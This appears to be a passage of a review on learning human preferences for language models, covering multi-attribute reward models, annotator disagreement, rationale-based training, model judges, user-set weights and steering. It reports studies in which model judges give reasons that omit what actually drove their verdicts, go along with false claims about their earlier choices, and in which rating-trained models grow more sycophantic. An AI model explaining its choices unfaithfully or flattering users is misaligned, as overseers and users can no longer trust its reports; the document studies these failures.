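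The 0.6% has two possible explanations. People may judge the qualities first and base their verdict on them, or they may pick a favourite and then mark it as better on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Pan and colleagues' totals imply that in about 93% of the 3,515 verdicts with a clear winner, the person's quality judgements all favoured the same answer or were tied. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary data in which one answer is simply better and neither is harmful.

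Evidence from the other datasets makes some halo effect plausible. In PRISM, ratings of how well an answer did on a quality closely tracked ratings of how important that quality was to the choice, except for safety. Both sets of ratings were only weakly related to what the same people had called important in the survey, though Kirk and colleagues point out that the conversations, the models or the task design could also explain this. The HelpSteer3 guidelines required the preference to match the difference in helpfulness ratings.

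The component swap can't separate the two explanations because it changes whose judgements go into the calculation but not the annotation form. A direct test would ask some annotators only for verdicts and others only for quality judgements, or ask the same people for each on different days. The result would matter for any learner that, like Basu and colleagues', counts a choice and the reason for it as separate evidence.

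### Separate scores and disagreements

The simplest way to use quality ratings is to train a reward model to predict each one separately, then add up the predictions with weights, as in the rewards for robots. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared a model that did this for five qualities with one that predicted only overall helpfulness. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with a known winner. They chose the five weights by trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping those that did best on RewardBench itself. Even with that advantage, the five-quality model scored 92.4, against 93.0 for helpfulness alone.

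The separate scores therefore didn't make the reward model more accurate, but they make it easier to inspect. A developer can see, for example, that an answer scored high on verbosity and low on complexity.

Averaging scores hides such differences. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contains GPT-4's ratings of each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A popular version averages the four ratings and labels the highest-scoring answer the winner. Developers have trained open chatbots such as Zephyr-7B on these labels. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) argues that whenever helpfulness and safety conflict, the label has to favour one of them, which forces a value choice.

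A single label also hides disagreements between annotators. HelpSteer2 kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then discarded the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart and the 22% where they averaged out to a near tie. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing the judgements that disagree raises agreement.

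Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement isn't noise, which weakens the case for filtering it out. Annotators were split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. The table shows the five most common across the two datasets. A pair can have more than one cause.

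| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

When one person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and annotators could reasonably prefer either. But standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when trained on every individual judgement. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer, which made it much better at identifying the pairs where annotators disagreed.

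The separate judgements of each quality in MultiPref could help explain why annotators prefer different answers. If two annotators agree on every quality but choose different winners, they probably weigh the qualities differently. If they disagree about which answer is more truthful, one of them may have missed an error, and changing the weights won't correct that.

Asking for more detail can also make other signals less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of each preference, which a reward model can use along with its direction. Using agreement among the four MultiPref annotators as the measure of strength raised the score on a newer version of RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as clear or slight raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time didn't help, although Jiang and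 colleagues had used it successfully for phone contracts. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's extra questions lengthened the recorded times and hid their relationship to preference strength.

### Training on the reasons

Researchers can also train models directly on annotators' justifications. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to read two answers, write a justification like the annotators', and then say which answer was better. They compared it with versions that wrote less.

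| What the model learned to write | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the winner | 90.0 |
| The winner in a sentence, sometimes with a brief reason | 88.4 |
| The full justification and the winner | 88.1 |

The human reasons made the model slightly worse. The researchers suggest that it can learn why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They caution that their dataset was small, at about 6,600 pairs, and that annotators wrote in a free style. All three versions did worse than the team's best conventional reward model, which scored 94.1. In 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues had models write their own analysis and rewarded them only for matching people's ratings and rankings.

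Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, got a better result by using reasons to train the model that writes the answers. They started from direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains a language model on the comparisons themselves with the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it than it was before training. They then added a second term to the loss:

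$$L = -\log P(\text{choice}) - \gamma \log P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{choice})$$

The rationale is a text explaining why the preferred answer is better, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The second term trains the model to write that explanation given the prompt, both answers and the winner. As in Nayak and colleagues' network, no formula links the explanation to a particular weight.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs from a dataset called Orca. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training. With ordinary training, the win rate levelled off at about 60% after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, it reached that level at 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. Rationales reduced the number of pairs needed but didn't save computing time, because the model also has to learn from the text of each rationale.

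Models, not people, wrote the rationales. In the main experiments, the model being trained wrote them after the researchers told it which answer had won. In UltraFeedback, one of the datasets they used, the winners also came from GPT-4's ratings rather than human choices. Such rationales can't show what a particular person was thinking. They can only add the model's guess at why such an answer might win, along with more text to learn from.

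The content of the rationales still mattered. When the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each described a different pair, the resulting model beat the one trained on the originals less than 1% of the time. When they reversed the rationales' meaning, the model won 10% of the time. General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and conciseness, improved the model faster than detailed ones, perhaps because the same few qualities apply to many pairs.

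Some of the gain may come from a preference for short answers. When trained on Orca with rationales, the model gave answers less than a fifth as long as those it gave after ordinary training. The preferred answers in Orca were already shorter on average than the rejected ones, but the model had not learned this preference from ordinary training. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The shorter answers were slightly more accurate on a trivia test, at 35.7% against 34.9%.

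These experiments show that plausible explanations can make preference training more efficient, but they don't show what people's own reasons would add. Researchers could test this more fairly by training one model on HelpSteer2's human justifications and another on machine-written rationales for the same pairs, using the same loss, and having people judge the models' answers.

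## Language models as judges that explain their choices

Language models now do much of the judging as well as the explaining, mainly because they cost so little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of one human-labelled comparison at about $1.30, and the price of a comparison written by one model and labelled by another at one or two cents. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares ways of choosing the answers to label, also used a large model instead of human annotators because it was cheaper.

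Model judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Banerjee and colleagues had two people and a model compare the same 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness. The model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the model agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. Both people co-wrote the paper, and 50 pairs is a small sample.

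With equal budgets of up to $1,000, training on model-labelled data worked at least as well as training on human data. Most of the gains came within the first few hundred dollars, though, and $13,000 of human data did better on helpfulness for two of the three models. A model also scored the results, which may favour data that models produced. More labels can't remove a model's bias either. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), that bias arises wherever the model's preferences differ from people's.

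Researchers can use a feature query to ask a model judge which criterion decided its verdict. The reply is also generated text, and according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), such explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision. People's explanations can be wrong too, but a model's are easier to check because a researcher can give a model thousands of choices, vary the attributes at random, and see which ones change the verdict.

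### Picking a winner when the criteria conflict

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called TradeoffBench to see what model judges do when criteria conflict. Its simple tasks have five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one task, the judge compares two answers to the question of whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both are correct, but answer A includes the two supporting facts that the instructions require and exceeds the nine-word limit, while answer B keeps to the limit and leaves out one of the facts. The better answer depends on the weights for completeness and brevity, which the instructions don't give.

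In the main test, the models received an exact list of which answer was better on each criterion, so they didn't have to read the answers. They had to apply plain dominance, calling the pair undetermined if each answer was better on at least one criterion. They were not allowed to invent weights or pick the answer that won on most criteria.

Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), run without step-by-step reasoning, applied the rule correctly to all 2,855 pairs that had no conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner, from 9% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

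Pan and colleagues then swapped the answers' positions and asked again. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same answer both times, it always chose the one that won on more criteria, which the rule had banned. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first on 766 of the conflicting pairs. Any criterion it named as the reason for one of those verdicts would probably be wrong, because the order had decided the verdict.

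Three models judged every possible pattern of scores with and without reasoning. They picked an unsupported winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements without reasoning and in only two with it. In one of those two, the model wrote that the criteria split four to one, then declared the majority's choice the winner anyway.

The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which reasons before answering, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the rule, it withheld judgement all 400 times. When the instructions left the trade-offs open and allowed an explanation, it picked a winner 176 times (44.0%), although its own scores showed a conflict every time. The table sorts those 176 verdicts by the reason it gave.

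| Grounds for the verdict | Number of verdicts |
|---|---|
| The winner was better on more criteria | 33 |
| A reason involving a particular criterion | 12 |
| Some criteria outweighed others | 7 |
| Ambiguous | 5 |
| Descriptions of the criteria, not linked to the verdict | 46 |
| An overall preference and nothing more | 21 |
| No explanation | 52 |

The last three rows cover 119 verdicts, or 29.8% of the 400 conflicts, in which the model didn't state the premise behind its choice. It seems to have assumed that the answer favored by more criteria was better. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 5% of conflicts with one criterion on each side, 66% of those that split two to one, and 96% of those that split four to one. Whenever it picked a winner in an uneven split, it picked the answer with more criteria on its side. Only 19 of its verdicts came with a reason that a learner could turn into a statement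 about weights. But the instructions permitted an explanation without requesting one, so a direct question might have produced more reasons.

On real requests from the MultiPref dataset, the model explained its choices more often. When its own scores conflicted, it picked a winner 36 times and stated the premise in 29 of those cases. However, for 23 of the pairs, four annotators agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, and the criteria conflicted. Under the strict rule, GPT-6.1-sol should have withheld judgement on all of these, but it declared a winner in 16 of 45 judgements because its own scores contained no conflict. An explanation based on those scores would be consistent with the verdict but would not describe what the annotators saw.

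### Comparing the reasons with the choices

Testing a model's stated reason requires knowing what actually influenced its choice. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, measured both for twelve models, from the small Llama 3.2 to Claude Fable 5. Each model chose one of five invented hotels for a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability, then gave a reason in one or two sentences.

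The researchers randomized each hotel's attributes and position in the list, so if models consistently chose hotels with a given attribute more or less often, that attribute must be the cause. Each model made 3,024 choices in the main test. An attribute's influence is the largest change it caused in the chance of a recommendation, and its share is its influence divided by the total for all attributes.

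| Attribute | Largest change, in percentage points | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 31.7 | 35.7% |
| Price | 30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | 11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 8.3 | 9.4% |
| Place in the list | 3.7 | 4.1% |
| Chain or independent | 1.8 | 2.0% |
| Date of latest review | 1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management replies to reviews | 0.1 | 0.1% |

They then counted how often each model's reasons mentioned each attribute and compared that ranking with the ranking by influence. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, ran from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69. The reasons are therefore informative, but rating and price account for nearly 70% of the influence, so a model that always mentioned those two would get the top of the ranking right without any insight into its own choices.

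The mismatches are more serious for anyone who wants to use the models' reasons. No model mentioned the hotel's place in the list in more than 0.7% of its reasons, though being listed first was worth about as much as a $12 cut in the nightly price. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, first place raised the chance of a recommendation by about 26 percentage points. Models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews. By contrast, one model mentioned brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand's average share of influence was 2.0%.

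These figures aren't perfectly comparable. The 2.0% is an average over all twelve models, and the model that mentioned brand most may have given it more weight than the others did. Each stated reason also concerns a single choice, while influence is averaged over thousands, so brand could have tipped some close decisions. Still, an attribute with so little effect seems unlikely to explain half of any model's choices. Asking for the reason before the choice did not change any attribute's effect by more than 0.8 points. Two of the three authors work for Fandaqah, a hospitality company that also supplied the computing.

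In an earlier study, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) told six judges that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped these irrelevant labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points, but none of its reasons mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons. On creative writing, it shifted by 29 points but mentioned the date only 5% of the time. A judge may therefore mention an influence in one kind of task and leave it out in another.

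A second model is a weak check on the reasons a model gives for its choices. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges rated whether explanations of denied requests gave the correct reasons. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones only slightly better than chance.

### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

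Feature queries often come after the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly models hold to their choices at that point, adapting a psychology experiment that Wu also ran on people. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Wu then told each model that it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that answer stronger.

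Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first called answer A unhelpful and repetitive and praised B for steering towards practical steps. After the false statement, it praised A for addressing the request directly and criticised B for an unnecessary tangent. Models accepted the false statement more often when their first choice differed from the human label, which Wu used as a sign of a weak preference.

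The models could still see their first reply, so they only had to read it to object. To find out how much they relied on their written reasons, Wu repeated the test with a first reply that contained just the letter of the chosen answer. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models kept objecting almost every time, and one became harder to mislead. Wu concludes that some models detect the false statement by comparing it with their earlier text. Since the letter was still visible, models that accepted the statement may also have been going along with the user.

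Most models switched their choice under pressure. In another version, the message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then switched 91.4% of the time. This figure excludes two of the fifteen models, for which a coding error mixed the two manipulations. A reason collected after a leading question may therefore defend an answer the model had rejected, though switching doesn't prove that the model was wrong about its original reasons. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often.

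### What a named criterion is worth as data

When a judge names a criterion, that is useful evidence of what decided its verdict if the judge names the criterion much more often when it was decisive than when it wasn't. Suppose a judge names brand in 60% of the cases where brand was decisive and in 50% of the others. If a learner starts with a 50% belief that brand was decisive, hearing the judge name it raises that belief to only 55%. If the second rate were 5%, the belief would rise to 92%. Researchers can estimate both rates for a particular judge by randomising attributes, much as Baig and colleagues did, and should do so separately for each kind of task.

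Omissions deserve less trust than mentions. A learner that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant, as Peng and colleagues' learner does, would infer from the reasons the models gave for their hotel choices that the number of reviews hardly mattered. An omission also can't rule out that list position influenced a choice, because the models almost never mentioned it.

Training can make a model's reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random weights on five attributes of a product such as a flat or a refrigerator. The models saw example choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked how heavily the models weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights implied by the models' choices (0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50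 for GPT-4o-mini), while the original models' reports showed almost no correlation.

The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had. A correlation of 0.75 leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unexplained, but a stated weight can serve as a rough starting estimate.

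Having judges write notes before they score can help too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and locked the notes before any scoring or ranking. This made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels than they were under the usual procedure.

Even an accurate explanation describes the judge's preferences, not those of the people it stands in for. In the hotel audit, eco-certification was the third most influential attribute, while studies of human travellers usually find it minor. A developer who trained on those verdicts would pass the models' preferences on to users. Accurate explanations would make this easier to notice but would not prevent it.

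Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the scores separate from the trade-off between criteria. The model scores each criterion, and a short program applies the admissible weights. A model may help people work out the trade-off, as long as they record it before the program uses it. Anyone can then use the scores and weights to work out which criteria decided the verdict, but someone still has to choose the weights.

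## Weights that users set themselves

The person asking the question is an obvious choice to set the weights. Since 2023, researchers have built language models that take the weights as an input, so two users can get different answers to the same question from the same model. A system uses feature queries to infer a user's weights, whereas these models let the user set the weights and change them at any time. Someone who can only rank the attributes could first convert the ranking into centroid weights.

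### Adding up attribute scores

The simplest system writes several answers, has a reward model score each one on every attribute, multiplies the scores by the user's weights, adds them up, and shows the answer with the highest total. Suppose someone asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, and the system has three candidates with scores between 0 and 1. The last three columns give the totals for three users, with each user's weight on helpfulness listed before their weight on brevity.

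| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Short | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Each user gets a different answer. A user gets the long answer when the weight on helpfulness is above about 0.67 and the short answer when it is below about 0.43. Changing the weight between those points doesn't change the answer.

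The weights work as the user intends only if the scores are on the same scale. If the reward model scored brevity from 0 to 10 instead, the first user's totals would be 1.12, 1.76 and 2.04. The short answer would get the highest total, although this user said that helpfulness counts four times as much. Some researchers therefore subtract each reward's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation.

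*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts a constant from each reward for every prompt. This would not fix the example, because it shifts every answer's total by the same amount and so can't change the winner of a weighted sum. It does help a system that maximises the lowest score, where a reward that always runs below the others would otherwise be the only one that affects the result.

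Some reasonable compromises can't win under any weights. Suppose the medium answer scored only 0.5 on both attributes. It would still be briefer than the long answer and more helpful than the short one, but its total would be 0.50 under any weights, while the higher of the other two totals would always be at least 0.58. On a graph of helpfulness against brevity, the medium answer lies below the straight line that joins the other two, and no choice of weights gives such a point the highest total. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, give this as one reason not to rely on weighted sums alone.

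In one sense, the medium answer should lose under a weighted sum, because giving the long answer half the time and the short answer the other half would average 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.55 on brevity, both higher than the medium answer's scores. But each user sees only one answer, so someone who wanted a moderate one would get an extreme one. Choosing the answer whose lowest score is highest would solve this, as would letting the user ask for 0.5 on each attribute.

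### Training a model to follow the setting

Writing several answers and discarding all but one is wasteful, so researchers have trained models to write the requested kind of answer directly. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, did this with target values, in four steps:

1. They trained a model on human-labelled conversations to predict seven attributes of an answer, such as quality, humour and toxicity, each from 0 to 9.
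2. They used that model to label more conversations.
3. They trained a second model to write each answer, given the question and the answer's labels.
4. They had the second model write new answers with quality set to 9, labelled these with the first model, and trained on them again.

A user can then set humour to 6, and the model writes the kind of answer that had this label in training. Bad answers are also useful data, because the model learns them as examples of low quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, adding the labels raised the model's score from 80% to 96% of ChatGPT-3.5's. Dong and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the quality label.

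A target can be impossible to reach. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no length. Such a summary may not exist, and the model's behaviour is then unpredictable. The paper's method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts weights in the prompt instead of targets. During training, the system draws a question and random weights, writes several answers, and keeps the one with the highest weighted total. It then trains the model to give that answer to that question with those weights, and repeats the process.

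Every choice of weights is achievable, because some answer always has the highest weighted total. Weights can also be negative, and with 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, the model wrote shorter answers. But users can't use weights to set the amount of an attribute. Someone who needs a 100-word summary can ask a target-based model for a low verbosity value, while a weight only sets how much helpfulness to give up for brevity. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested two attributes on one seven-billion-parameter model, which stayed competitive with ordinary preference training.

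*Controllable Preference Optimization (2024)* also gives the model separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM method steers a model towards the requested values but doesn't explicitly enforce them. A second version samples several answers to each request and trains the model towards those that best fit the values.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved this kind of training to the beginning, when a model first learns to predict text. Their three-billion-parameter model reads descriptions of the coming passage, drawn from 844 groups of features, through a channel that the text can't alter. It responded more strongly to its settings than comparable open models did to prompts or changes to their internal activations, and it held up better when an adversary tried to steer it back.

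### Blending separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model for each reward and then averaged the copies. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and the blend uses the user's coefficients $\lambda_i$, which add up to one:

$$\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2 + \dots + \lambda_n\theta_n$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes all the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$. For a user who wants 70% completeness and 30% factual accuracy, each parameter of the blend is 0.7 times its value in the completeness copy plus 0.3 times its value in the accuracy copy. Averaging works here because the copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. Averaging two neural networks usually gives a network that performs badly, and the method fails for models trained from scratch.

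The alternative is to train a new model for every weighting that a user might want. Rame and colleagues compared the two approaches on summaries, measuring how far the available trade-offs fall short of an ideal point (lower is better). Blending scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for retraining. Blending two copies gave almost the same range of trade-offs as many separate training runs. But blending requires storing a model for every attribute and making a new blend for every setting.

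Wang, Gui and colleagues combine the models' probabilities instead of their parameters:

$$P(\text{answer}) \propto P_1(\text{answer})^{\lambda_1}\, P_2(\text{answer})^{\lambda_2} \cdots P_n(\text{answer})^{\lambda_n}$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, one long and one short. The model trained for helpfulness gives the long one an 80% chance, and the model trained for brevity gives it 10%. With equal coefficients, the long answer gets $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.28$ and the short one $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.42$. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the long answer a 40% chance. Wang, Gui and colleagues proved that this mixture is exactly what training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce, provided all the models start from the same point and training holds them equally close to it.

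The proof concerns whole answers, but a system has to apply the formula one word at a time, which only approximates the result. The experiments also used a version that chooses the coefficients to help the worst-performing objective, so they don't show how well the method follows a user's own weights.

### Mixing in rewards as the model writes

A reward model that scores only finished answers can't guide the next word. An autoregressive reward model can, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The system multiplies this by the main model's probability:

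$$P(\text{token}) \propto P_{\text{base}}(\text{token}) \times P_{\text{reward}}(\text{token} \mid v)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $v$ holds the user's weights, and $\beta$ sets how strongly they act, with smaller values giving them more influence. This $\beta$ is not the rationality coefficient. Suppose that after three sentences the main model gives a 70% probability to continuing and 30% to stopping, while the reward model, with a high weight on brevity, gives 20% and 80%. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.14 for continuing and 0.24 for stopping, so the system stops 63% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it stops 46% of the time. The main model never changes, so a small reward model can steer a much larger one.

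*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes how the method developed. GenARM (2024) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. PARM (2025) trained a single reward model on randomly drawn weights so that it could take any user's weights as input. *UniARM* (2026) also uses a single model and reports better trade-offs than its predecessors. The common-agency paper adds a step that treats the objectives as parties in a game and works out a compromise among the 50 most likely next tokens.

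Banerjee, Layek and colleagues let the user weight empathy, sensitivity, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness, but leave safety out of the weighted sum because a large enough gain in empathy could otherwise outweigh a dangerous instruction. They first change the model's parameters to remove what it would learn from harmful examples, then apply the user's weights.

### Settings in today's assistants

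The settings in commercial assistants are simpler. OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the choices for warmth as More, Default and Less. The settings apply across chats, alongside a general personality, the user's written instructions and saved memories.

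OpenAI says that a saved preference for serious responses, or instructions during a conversation, may override a chosen personality. Some requests also limit a personality's effect. For example, if a user with the Friendly personality asks for Python code, ChatGPT writes the code without the usual friendly remarks.

Anthropic distinguishes styles, which control how Claude formats and delivers its answers, from profile and project instructions, which supply context and guidance. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the company is withdrawing the preset Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles and turning users' own styles into skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. A Learning style will remain as a skill.

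These settings are not weights in the sense used for reward functions. "More warmth" gives a direction without an amount, and it doesn't specify what the assistant should sacrifice when warmth takes extra words and the user also wants short answers.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with finer controls, which it creates from phrases in a prompt. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter, and a request for a table becomes a switch. The settings change the probabilities of the next tokens, and the user can click on a control to see which parts of the text it affected. In a study, 12 people got closer to a target style with these controls than with written prompts alone, and found the system easier to control and understand.

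### Whether the answer moves as requested

A setting may have the intended effect, but only weakly. Dong and colleagues gave their model 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, with its toxicity setting at 0, 3, 6 and 9. A separate classifier, which scores text from 0 to 1, gave averages of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The averages rose with the setting, but going from 0 to 9 added only 0.04, and more than half of that came from the first step. The test also couldn't show whether other qualities changed at the same time.

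Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both problems. They asked models to rewrite texts and placed the original $z_0$, the requested result $z^*$ and the actual result $\hat z$ as points in a space with one axis for each attribute. The steering error is the distance between $z^*$ and $\hat z$. They then split it in two:

- **Miscalibration** is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
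- **Side effects** are the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.8. It made half the requested change, so miscalibration is 0.5. Formality also rose by 0.3, out of a total movement of 0.36 (the Euclidean distance between the two texts' scores), so the side-effect score is 0.83.

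Chang and colleagues tested 2,048 requests with four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing results at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.72, the best in the Llama family. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change, but neither larger nor newer models had much smaller side effects. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

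One cause is that some attributes tend to go together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 usually made it more formal too. The steering error was 0.40 when the requested changes in difficulty and formality were in the same direction and 0.54 when they were in opposite directions. More detailed prompts improved the size of the changes but left severe side effects.

The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This test had only two attributes, one of which was supposed to change, so its figures aren't comparable with those above.

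| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error made the model much better at changing the text by the right amount, but did not reduce the side effects. The original model's side-effect score was low partly because it had simply copied the text in 13% of cases. The training also closed the gap in side effects between requests that changed both attributes in the same direction and requests that changed them in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes separately. But the gap closed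 mainly because side effects on the easier, same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on the opposed requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

Researchers have found similar problems with steering vectors, which are directions that a system adds to a network's internal activations to bring out a trait. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), adding a weighted sum of several vectors raised every value by nearly the same amount. The paper's measure of specific control is zero when all values rise equally, and the best uncorrected version scored only 5.9%. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found that some traits were much easier to steer than others. Vectors taken from examples of a writing style could also become less effective when the model had to write summaries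 or emails.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides tests for whether steering reduces a model's language quality, general ability or safety. A model can also respond strongly to steering without faithfully representing the intended perspective. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a demographic label in a prompt may trigger an exaggerated stereotype instead.

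### Weights learned from a person's ratings

A system can also learn a person's settings from their past ratings, so they don't have to choose them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant discussed four kinds of topic with four models side by side, without knowing which model was which.

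The first model was a generic Llama model with eight billion parameters. The researchers trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the same data, but also learned a short code for each person, which the system placed before every prompt. The code is a weighted mix of components that all users share, and training sets the weights. The components have no names, so nobody could set their weights by hand, unlike the weights on helpfulness or brevity. The fourth model received a written description of the person in its prompt.

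| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Price people would pay per week, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled ratings gave about three quarters of the gain. The personal code added only 1.5 points out of 100, and the difference between the two was not significant when people ranked the models after whole conversations. One reason may be a lack of data. The original dataset has about 46 ratings per person, and the models had been told to keep all the rated answers under 50 words.

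Answer length explains part of the results. The odds that people chose a model were 1.57 times as high for every extra 100 characters in its first answer, and the trained models wrote longer answers. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with personal codes kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The model given a description of the person in its prompt did worse mostly because its answers were shorter.

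Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.5 and 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. People gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, even when the answers were the same length. Probably few users would turn up a setting labelled "flattery", so learning from ratings can give an attribute a weight that people wouldn't choose for themselves.

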